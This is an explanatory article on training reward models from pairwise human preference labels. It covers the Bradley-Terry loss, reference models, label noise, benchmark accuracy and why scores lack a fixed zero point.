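# Training a preference classifier on pairwise human judgements without a reference model

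## What pairwise preference labels and reference models are

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods where people show a model what they want by choosing between outputs, instead of writing rules or example answers. Developers use it for chatbots, image generators and other systems whose outputs have no single correct form. One approach is to train a separate network, a *preference classifier*, to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The classifier can then rank new outputs or steer the system that produces them.

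Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to "just say you were busy". A person reads both and picks the first. The dataset then stores the prompt and both answers, with a label marking the first as chosen and the second as rejected. This record is called a *preference pair*. It doesn't show how much better the first answer was, or whether either was any good.

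A rating works differently. In the ratings procedure that *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes, the annotator gives each answer a value on its own, without weighing it against another. With invented ratings, the same two answers would produce these records:

| | Preference pair | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the annotator judges | both answers together | one answer at a time |
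| What the dataset keeps | prompt; chosen: the apology; rejected: "busy" | prompt, the apology, 5; prompt, "busy", 2 |

Ratings convert easily into pairs, since an item rated 5 beats one rated 2, but the ratings can't be recovered from the choice. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, that pairs derived from separate ratings tend to be a weaker signal than direct comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps any ratings separately.

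### Why people compare instead of rating

The usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people give them more consistently than absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues reached this view while training simulated robots and game-playing programs for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. Consistent absolute scores were much harder to get, especially for goals such as a good backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with text. In early experiments, people asked for an absolute number could not draw fine distinctions consistently.

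A better test than those practitioners' remarks is to have the same people judge the same items both ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aspect. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Part of the difference may still come from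 the coarse scale, because rating 50 paintings from 1 to 5 forces many ties.

Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found the same pattern among eight people who judged how well captions fitted images. Comparisons were faster and produced more agreement. This evidence is weaker because most pairs in the comparison task were about two points or more apart on a five-point scale, which made the choices easy.

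People also disagree about comparisons when the two outputs are close. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices between short texts, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. A preference label therefore records one person's choice, and the next person might well prefer the other output.

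Comparisons also produce an order in arbitrary units rather than scores on a set scale, as Zhao and colleagues point out. To place their paintings on the 1–5 scale, the researchers had to return to the ratings and use the paintings the experts agreed on as fixed points.

### Generators and their probabilities

The *generator* is the model whose outputs are supposed to match what people prefer. In the case of the late assignment it is a language model, which writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product:

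$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Twenty-four tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about six in a hundred million, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality. Because these products get so small, researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result measures how likely the model is to write the answer, not how much people would like it. Preference training tries to make the two match more closely.

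Many image generators are *diffusion models*. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real images in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate the noise in an image at any given step. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the image is clean. *PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell-shaped distribution centred on a value the network supplies. Although the probability of a single step is easy to compute, the probability of the finished image is hard to compute because countless noisy paths lead to the same image. This makes training losses that need the generator's own probability for an output harder to apply to images.

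### Scores and preference classifiers

A preference classifier does not need these probabilities. It usually takes a prompt and one output and returns a *score*, a single number that is meaningful only relative to another output's score. It predicts a choice by comparing the scores of the two outputs. If the polite email advice gets 1.3 and the curt advice gets −0.4, the classifier predicts that people prefer the polite one, and a wider gap would make the prediction more confident. Scores of 101.3 and 99.6 would give the same prediction, because the gap is still 1.7. Papers on language models mostly call such a network a *reward model*.

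The classifier has its own output and is trained separately from the generator, though both may derive from the same earlier model. Ziegler and colleagues started their classifier as a copy of the language model and replaced the last layer with a new one that returns a single number.

Statisticians have long calculated scores from match results alone, which works well when each contestant has played many matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a public chatbot leaderboard with a typical preference dataset. The leaderboard compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 matches per model, which is enough to estimate each model's score directly. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, and the answers that matter most are new ones that nobody has judged.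 The scores therefore have to come from features that answers share, which a network can learn.

The statistics behind this come from psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a law of comparative judgement, which assumes that the impression an item makes varies from one judgement to the next along a bell curve. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model follows from a slightly different and mathematically more convenient assumption about the variation. The Elo system in chess uses the same idea. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted deep networks to people's choices between clips, then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make programs earn high scores from those networks. About an hour of a person's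 time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change the style of their writing. Researchers applied it to summaries in 2020, and in 2022 OpenAI used preference learning to train InstructGPT to follow instructions helpfully. Researchers then extended the approach to image, audio and video generators.

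### What a reference model is for

Unlike the programs in the 2017 experiments, which began with random weights, a language model that has already learned to write can lose skills during training, such as grammar, coherence and staying on topic. If training rewards only a high score, the model can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues expected training without a constraint to produce incoherent text, so they kept a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the trained model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and averages it over texts that the trained model writes.

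A *reference model* is a frozen copy of the generator whose output probabilities serve as a baseline in a training loss. It keeps the trained generator near its starting point, and therefore near the kind of text the reward model learned to score. The reward model's scores may be worthless on text far outside that range. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also measures probabilities against a frozen copy.

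The *base model* is the generator before any preference training or steering. The same weights often serve as both base model and reference model, but the base model produces outputs, while the reference model supplies numbers used to compute a loss.

Computing those numbers takes extra memory and computation, because each training example has to run through the frozen copy as well as the model in training. *DiReCT* (2026), a paper on video generation that proposes a less demanding alternative to DPO, states that this doubles both memory and the computation for these runs. For total training memory, a doubling looks too high, because a frozen copy needs its weights but not the gradients and running averages that training keeps for every weight. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training large language models, the saved training state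 of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB, and the weights account for a third of it. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of that model would need about 311 GiB, which is still a lot of hardware. If the dataset is fixed, developers can run the copy over it once, store the probabilities and unload the copy.

A reference model also introduces its own errors. Its probabilities date from before the preference training, and the loss uses them as a baseline without correcting them. If the reference model assigns a very low probability to a good answer because the phrasing is unusual, the penalty discourages the trained model from making that answer common, however much people like it. Wang and colleagues list bias and instability from the reference model among their reasons for training a preference classifier instead.

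### Two meanings of "reference-free"

In work on preference training, *reference-free* means that the training loss contains no reference model. The base model may still be needed after training. Wang and colleagues call their method reference-free, but it generates every image with an existing diffusion model, whose weights stay unchanged, and uses the classifier only to adjust the sampling steps.

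In work on evaluation, a reference is a correct answer. Older measures of machine translation and summarisation, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. A measure that needs no such text is reference-free in this second sense, even if its training loss used a reference model. Broukhim and colleagues instead call a human judgement "reference-based" whenever the annotator has another item to compare with, so every preference pair is reference-based, including the pairs used to train a reference-free classifier.

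*ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, October 2026) shows how easily the meanings of "reference" can be confused. It studies models that predict a video of what a robot will do from the commands it receives. Many existing reward measures for such models compare the predicted video with a recording of what really happened. The paper's "reference-free" reward model scores a predicted video without the recording, but recordings still shaped its training. No person judged the 506,300 pairs in the dataset. About 156,300 pairs compare the robot's actual commands with altered ones for the same real video. The other 350,000 compare two generated videos, ranked by image-similarity measures of the kind that require a real video for comparison. The training objective for improving a video generator with this reward model also included a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model.

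## Turning a choice between two outputs into a classification loss

A preference pair records only which of two outputs a person preferred, so it gives the network no target score to match. Training a classifier on such pairs requires a rule that converts two scores into a probability that one output is preferred, and a loss that is small when the output the person chose had a high probability. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which rests on an assumption about how people's judgements vary.

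### From noisy judgement to a probability

Sun and colleagues spell the assumption out. Every output has a fixed utility for its prompt, written $r$. An annotator perceives this utility with some personal error $b$, and picks whichever output has the larger total. The annotator therefore chooses output 1 over output 2 when

$$r_1 + b_1 > r_2 + b_2, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad b_2 - b_1 < r_1 - r_2$$

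Suppose that the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. The probability that such a variable falls below a value $t$ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$. Putting $r_1 - r_2$ in place of $t$ gives the Bradley-Terry probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

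The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a utility lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 3 gives 0.953.

With three or more outputs, the error differences between pairs can all be logistic if each output's error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians often use for the largest of many random values. The difference between outputs 1 and 3 has to equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, because both contain the error for output 2.

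This derivation assumes that each annotator is consistent and that the only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair. The same formula results if a single annotator's preferences vary from day to day. A probability of 0.69 could therefore mean that 69% of people always prefer the first output, or that everyone prefers it 69% of the time. A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish these cases.

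If the error difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, $P = \Phi(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models are hard to tell apart in practice, because dividing Thurstone's scores by about 1.7 makes the curves nearly coincide except in the tails. When the scores differ by 5, Bradley-Terry gives the lower-scoring output about a 1 in 150 chance of being preferred, and the rescaled Thurstone model gives it about 1 in 600. Neither model can represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because both give each output a single score.

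### One training step

The network estimates $r$. For text, developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the new layer combines the values in the network's internal representation of the last token into one score. Developers use the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that position has access to the whole prompt and answer. Such classifiers range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

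One step of training on a single pair goes as follows.

1. The network reads the prompt with the chosen output and returns a score, $r_w$.
2. The same network, with the same weights, reads the prompt with the rejected output and returns $r_l$.
3. The program subtracts the second score from the first. The result is the margin, $m = r_w - r_l$.
4. It computes the loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$.
5. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the optimiser moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

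In practice the program averages the loss over a batch of pairs before each update. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the same loss in another form:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_l - r_w}\right)$$

Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the joint probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded choices.

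The same network must score both outputs. If separate networks scored the chosen and rejected outputs, the first could learn to return 100 for everything and the second to return 0. The loss would be almost zero, but neither network would have learned anything about the outputs. A shared network can't do this because its input doesn't indicate whether an output was chosen or rejected.

The method is ordinary logistic regression with an unusual input. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of measured features, $r = w \cdot f$. Then

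$$r_w - r_l = w \cdot (f_w - f_l)$$

and the loss is that of a logistic regression whose input is the difference between two lists of features. Sun and colleagues trace this version to work by Springall in 1973, long before anyone applied it to language models. A deep network replaces the hand-picked features with learned ones. The regression needs no intercept, because any constant added to both scores disappears in the subtraction. Swapping the two outputs also changes a probability of 0.69 into exactly 0.31, with no need to train on both orders.

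The loss is also a two-way softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers with several classes. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r_1}$ gives back the sigmoid of the difference. The two classes are "the first output won" and "the second output won", so neither class means that an output is good. A mediocre answer can win against a bad one and lose to an excellent one. Predicting whether a single output is good requires a different loss and different labels.

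### A worked example

Suppose the network gives one output a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The softmax takes $e^{1.2} = 3.320$ and $e^{0.4} = 1.492$, so the first output's probability of winning is 3.320 divided by 4.812, or 0.690. The sigmoid of the margin, 0.8, gives the same number. The loss depends on what the annotator chose:

| Recorded winner | Margin | Probability given to the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient factor |
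|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scored 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| Output scored 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |

The gradient factor in the last column is $1 - \sigma(m)$, the probability the network gave to the choice the annotator did not make. It sets how hard the loss pushes on the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -(1 - \sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1 - \sigma(m)$$

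Training moves against the gradient, so the winner's score goes up and the loser's goes down by the same amount. If the scores could be adjusted directly, a gradient step with learning rate 1 on the first row would change them from 1.2 and 0.4 to 1.51 and 0.09, raising the predicted probability from 0.690 to 0.805. On the second row, the changes would be more than twice as large and in the opposite direction.

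Real scores are not free numbers, since they come from shared weights. The gradient for the weights, written $\theta$, is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1 - \sigma(m))\,(\nabla_\theta r_w - \nabla_\theta r_l)$$

An update can therefore raise or lower both scores, as long as the preferred output's score increases relative to the other's. In the final linear layer, any feature with the same value in both outputs cancels. If the two answers to the late-assignment question are equally polite, the pair has no direct effect on this layer's weight for politeness.

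*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* incorrectly states that gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores. The gradient factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises as the network becomes more confidently wrong, reaching 0.690 at a margin of −0.8 and 0.982 at −4. It falls for pairs that the network already ranks correctly, to 0.018 at a margin of 4. This matters for noisy data because if an annotator mislabels an easy pair, that pair affects the weights more than almost any other.

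### Why one comparison per output can be enough

The public chatbot leaderboard had enough votes to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. Sun and colleagues point out that a preference dataset with $N$ outputs typically has only $N/2$ comparisons, one for each pair. The number of random comparisons needed to estimate $N$ separate scores grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. For 20,000 outputs, that is on the order of 200,000 comparisons, but the dataset would have only 10,000.

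Separate scores would fail even before this shortage mattered. An output that won its only comparison would have no best finite score, because raising its score would always reduce the loss. Its opponent's score would likewise fall without limit. No comparison would connect that pair to any other. A new output would also have no score until it was compared and the scores were fitted again.

A network scores all outputs with one shared set of weights instead of fitting a separate score for each output, so every pair helps train those weights. Suppose people choose the politer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs that differ mainly in politeness, covering emails, complaints and cover letters. The loss is lowest when the network scores the politer answer about 0.85 higher, since $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.70. The network can learn this difference even though no answer appears twice, and can apply it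 to answers nobody has judged.

This works only if the features carry the information that people respond to. Sun and colleagues prove a version of the claim for a network that scores fixed embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising a prompt and answer. They assume that the true utility is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding and that training gets close to the best possible fit. Under these assumptions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The differences between scores also approach the true differences in utility over most of the embedding space, so the network recovers the utilities up to an added constant.

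The theorem shows that learning from sparse comparisons is possible in principle, but it is a poor guide to how many are needed. Its error bound shrinks more slowly for longer embeddings. The main term falls as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ describes how well-behaved the utility is and $d$ is the length of the embedding. With $k = 4$ and an embedding of 4,000 numbers, doubling the dataset would reduce that term by less than a tenth of one per cent. Practical classifiers learn faster than this, presumably because people's preferences depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has.

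The bound on errors in the score gap also helps in choosing which pairs to collect. It divides by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is close to the probability of winning, so an error of a given size in the probability produces a score error about 25 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.5. When one output is clearly better, it is therefore hard to estimate how much better. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare outputs of fairly similar quality, although people disagree most on those pairs.

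### Disagreement and wrong labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a careful annotator can choose the output with the lower utility. If the utility gaps between paired outputs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, only about 67.5% of labels favour the output with the higher utility. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure is 77.8%. Even a classifier that knew every utility exactly could predict the labels no more accurately than this. Sun and colleagues point out that more skilful annotators and more varied outputs have the same effect on label quality, since either one makes the gaps easier to see.

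*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of them preferred the more popular output. A classifier that always chose that output would then match only about 75% of individual labels.

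Wang, He and colleagues also examined MultiPref, where several people judged each pair. In 45.6% of the pairs, at least two annotators took opposite sides on which answer was better overall. This figure can't be compared directly with the 63%, because disagreement becomes more likely as the number of annotators grows. Agreement also depended heavily on the subject of the question. For harmlessness, 87.1% of the examples received fully consistent judgements.

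Disagreement between annotators doesn't by itself bias the classifier. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first output, the upward and downward pushes on the margin $m$ balance when $\sigma(m) = p$, so the classifier's probability matches the split. For example, a pair where 75% prefer the first output should settle at a margin of about 1.1. But most pairs have only one label, so the pushes have to balance across similar pairs.

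A large network may instead memorise individual training pairs. Each pair then has a fixed outcome, so no finite margin minimises the loss. Training keeps widening the gap between the two scores, raising confidence from 0.98 to 0.999 and beyond, even if a quarter of the public would have chosen the other output. The gap also keeps widening when the labels really are close to deterministic, though with more justification. Sun and colleagues play down the problem, arguing that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order. This is reasonable when the classifier is used to pick the best of several answers, but less so when another training process uses the size of the score, because the inflated gap then distorts the reward.

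*Label smoothing* is a simple remedy from ordinary classification. Instead of treating the recorded choice as certain, the loss treats it as correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$L_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best margin for a pair with a unanimous label is 2.2 instead of infinity, and the predicted probability is 0.9 instead of 1. In the worked example, the loss for the agreeing label becomes 0.451 and the gradient factor falls from 0.310 to 0.210. Smoothing makes predictions less accurate when the labels already reflect real disagreement. For a pair that splits people 75 to 25, it would lower the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.70.

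Smoothing also only slightly reduces the gradient from a mislabelled easy pair. At a margin of −4 its gradient factor is still 0.882, compared with 0.982 for the plain loss. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which makes the probability of the recorded choice $0.9\,\sigma(m) + 0.05$. At a margin of −4 the factor then drops to 0.240, because a random response becomes a plausible explanation for the label. This correction can also weaken the gradient from a correct label when the network's margin for the pair is badly wrong.

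Another approach is to correct the labels and keep the loss unchanged. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and trained a series of classifiers with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled more pairs using those human judgements as examples. To find more data where the current classifier was weakest, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each checked pair. For correctly ranked pairs, the number retrieved was proportional to the gradient factor, $1 - \sigma(m)$. In the second stage, they filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically, partly with a classifier trained only on pairs that people had verified.

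The results suggest that bad labels are a bigger obstacle than a shortage of labels. In tests on an early version of the dataset, a classifier trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set alone, while adding curated pairs helped steadily. The team then took pairs that the filters had discarded as backwards, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, and put them back. This raised their best classifier's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The filters must have identified many labels that were the wrong way round, at least by the standards of those benchmarks, because random noise in the original labels would not produce such a gain.

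The way annotators judged the pairs also affected the classifier's score. Liu and colleagues started with a classifier that averaged 71.0 and compared three ways of checking a batch of pairs by hand. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4. With a written guideline for each pair, they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines, code execution and other AI tools as well, to 74.2. The smallest gain may be noise, because the three batches differed by as much as 0.6 points before the experiment, but the largest is harder to explain that way. Using these tools also changes what the label means, because an annotator who looks up the facts records which answer is right, while someone reading quickly might have preferred the other one.

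Many recent datasets rely even less on human choice. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to compare the written reasoning that models produce before an answer. They used the same loss and the same kind of scoring layer, but a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled all 103,000 training pairs. It judged each pair several times in both orders, and the researchers kept only pairs with a consistent winner. This filter removes random errors and bias towards whichever text comes first, but it also removes the close pairs that would have trained the classifier to give uncertain predictions.

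The classifier's output can also represent disagreement. Wang, He and colleagues replaced the single score with a distribution of possible scores, which their network samples much as a diffusion model samples an image. When the classifier abstained on the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where it was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on one benchmark, so the distribution evidently contains useful information about reliability. Ordinary accuracy improved less, with the new classifier averaging 66.2 across a set of benchmarks, against 64.3 for the single-score classifier whose language model it reused.

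### How accurate these classifiers are now

Developers usually test a preference classifier by checking whether it gives the better output the higher score. On a two-way test, guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, lowers this baseline to 25% on most prompts by offering four answers, only one of them correct. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. One area tests whether the classifier can recognise an answer that obeys an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Another uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the classifier doesn't strongly favour one correct answer over another. Classifiers that did well on the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on this one.

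The table compares classifiers trained on pairs with two systems that write out their judgements. The figures come from Liu and colleagues and from *Skill-RM*, a June 2026 paper on combining different kinds of evaluation. RM-Bench tests whether a classifier can ignore an answer's style, and JudgeBench uses difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively better. Random guessing would score 50% on either.

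| System | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with flipped pairs | explicit scorer | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | explicit scorer | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | explicit scorer | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | explicit scorer | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Auto-Rubric, Qwen3 32B | judge with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
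| RationaleRM, Qwen3 30B | judge that explains its choice | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |

An explicit scorer with 8 billion parameters beats judges several times its size on most of these tests and needs only one pass through the network per answer. The Skywork series is still the standard to beat in papers from later in 2026. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a September paper on removing biases from reward models, lists the version with flipped pairs as the best on RM-Bench, at 96.0. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork scorer averages 90.3 on three benchmarks, against 87.2 for the paper's own method of judging answers by written criteria. But the general-purpose models in these comparisons mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and some were already competitive. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 86.2 on JudgeBench, above every Skywork classifier. These results don't establish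 how explicit scorers compare with the strongest general models of late 2026.

The loss explains little of the recent improvement. An earlier Skywork classifier, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 64.7 on RM-Bench, while its successor, trained on the new data, scored 92.8. Liu and colleagues also compared several classifiers built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and those with modified losses averaged below the original. They caution that this comparison covers only one model family. The starting model also matters. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 10 points higher than Qwen3 8B on RM-Bench.

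A classifier with a good average score can also have specific weaknesses. RM-Bench has a hard condition in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 classifier on the older Skywork data, and it scored 87.6 on the easy condition but 42.4 on the hard one, worse than guessing. It had learned to reward presentation, which probably helped it predict the training labels. The best Skywork classifier scores 93.5 on the hard condition, so better data can largely correct this fault. Classifiers still have difficulty judging whether an answer follows exact instructions. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this, *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 64.1 for the Skywork scorer and 81.9 for its own method, which can check an answer against each stated requirement. The Skywork scorer was far better on safety, at 96.7 against 72.4.

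Accuracy measures only how often the preferred output gets the higher score. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities are also right, so that choices predicted at 70% come true about 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration for classifiers on RewardBench 2 by converting the scores of the four answers into probabilities. The more accurate classifiers tended to be better calibrated, but the relationship was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and exact instructions. Because the test compares probabilities with correct answers rather than with the share of people who prefer an output, a classifier could pass it and still be badly wrong about how divided people are.

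A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will train a generator well. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 closely tracked how well a classifier picked the best of several answers, but was less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Those results could get much worse when the classifier and the generator came from different model families, even if the classifier ranked near the top of the benchmark.

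## What a relative objective learns and what it leaves undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Training can therefore teach a network how far one output should score above another, but it doesn't fix the zero point of the scale or establish that either output is good. A single score per output also may not be able to reproduce the choices people make.

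### The arbitrary zero point

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the basic result in a few lines. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. The margin between the chosen and rejected outputs becomes

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The margin is the same as before, and so are the predicted probability and the loss. The constant can be different for every prompt, which matters more than a single shift of the whole scale. Suppose two networks give these scores to the answers to two prompts:

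| Output | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late assignment, polite answer | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Late assignment, curt answer | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Maths question, correct answer | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Maths question, wrong answer | −2.0 | 3.0 |

Both networks have the same loss on these two pairs. The first network scores the polite email advice above the correct maths answer, while the second scores even the wrong maths answer above the email advice. More pairs would not settle which network is right, as long as each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

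A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. In this example the answer is wrong, but the best available answer to another prompt could get the same score. Training gives no basis for a rule such as "publish any answer that scores above 2".

Features that describe only the prompt cancel in the final layer when two outputs are compared, as does any feature the outputs share. In a real network, the offset between scores for different prompts therefore depends on the starting weights, any penalty for large weights, and side effects of learning other things. Scores for different prompts may be roughly comparable, but the loss doesn't make them comparable.

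Many uses of the scores are unaffected. Picking the best of several answers to one prompt needs only their order. Comparing the average scores of two generators is also safe if both answered the same prompts, because each prompt's constant appears once in each average and cancels. But the constants can distort the results when developers compare averages over different prompts or keep the highest-scoring examples from a whole dataset.

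Unlike the scores themselves, a margin has a meaning, which is the predicted log odds of the choice. These log odds depend on both how much better the output is and how carefully people judged it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes them as the real difference in quality multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. Without such habits, doubling annotators' attention to every pair would double all the margins, even though the outputs were the same.

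Fixing the zero point requires another kind of label. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives people an outside option for each prompt and defines an output's score as the log odds of people choosing the output over that option. A negative score then means the output is unacceptable, which an ordinary preference pair can't establish.

### Why a preferred output can still be bad

If 70% of people prefer one excellent answer to another, and 70% prefer one terrible answer to another, the ideal margin is 0.85 in both cases. The label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and prefers a cautious one to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same person would compare two longer answers.

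The same limit applies when developers use preference data to evaluate a whole generator. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only forms of win rate respect both people's preferences and how often the generator produces each output. Win rate is the share of comparisons the generator wins against a chosen opponent, so a generator can score 90% against a poor opponent and still produce mediocre work.

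In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) look at this problem in image generation. Their examples come from Pick-a-Pic v2, a large dataset of choices between generated images. Some preferred images have visible local faults or implausible details, and others have unnatural colours. These examples show that the problem exists, but the researchers selected them and did not measure how common such images are.

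The training experiment by Chen and colleagues offers only indirect support. They built 512 pairs, each with a professional photograph as the winner and a copy with a damaged region as the loser. They compared a generator tuned on these pairs with one tuned with DPO on 851,000 human preference pairs. For the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DPO raised most automated preference scores but lowered a measure of image quality from 4.09 to 3.96, while tuning on the photograph pairs raised it to 4.26. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, both methods improved quality.

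The experiment changed more than the labels, so it does not show that the winners in human preference data are not good enough. The new method has an extra first stage that pulls the generator towards the photographs, and without this stage the 512 pairs did worse than DPO on the automated preference scores. Popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai also worked better than photographs as winners on all six measures. Careful selection of the winners may therefore matter more than whether they are real.

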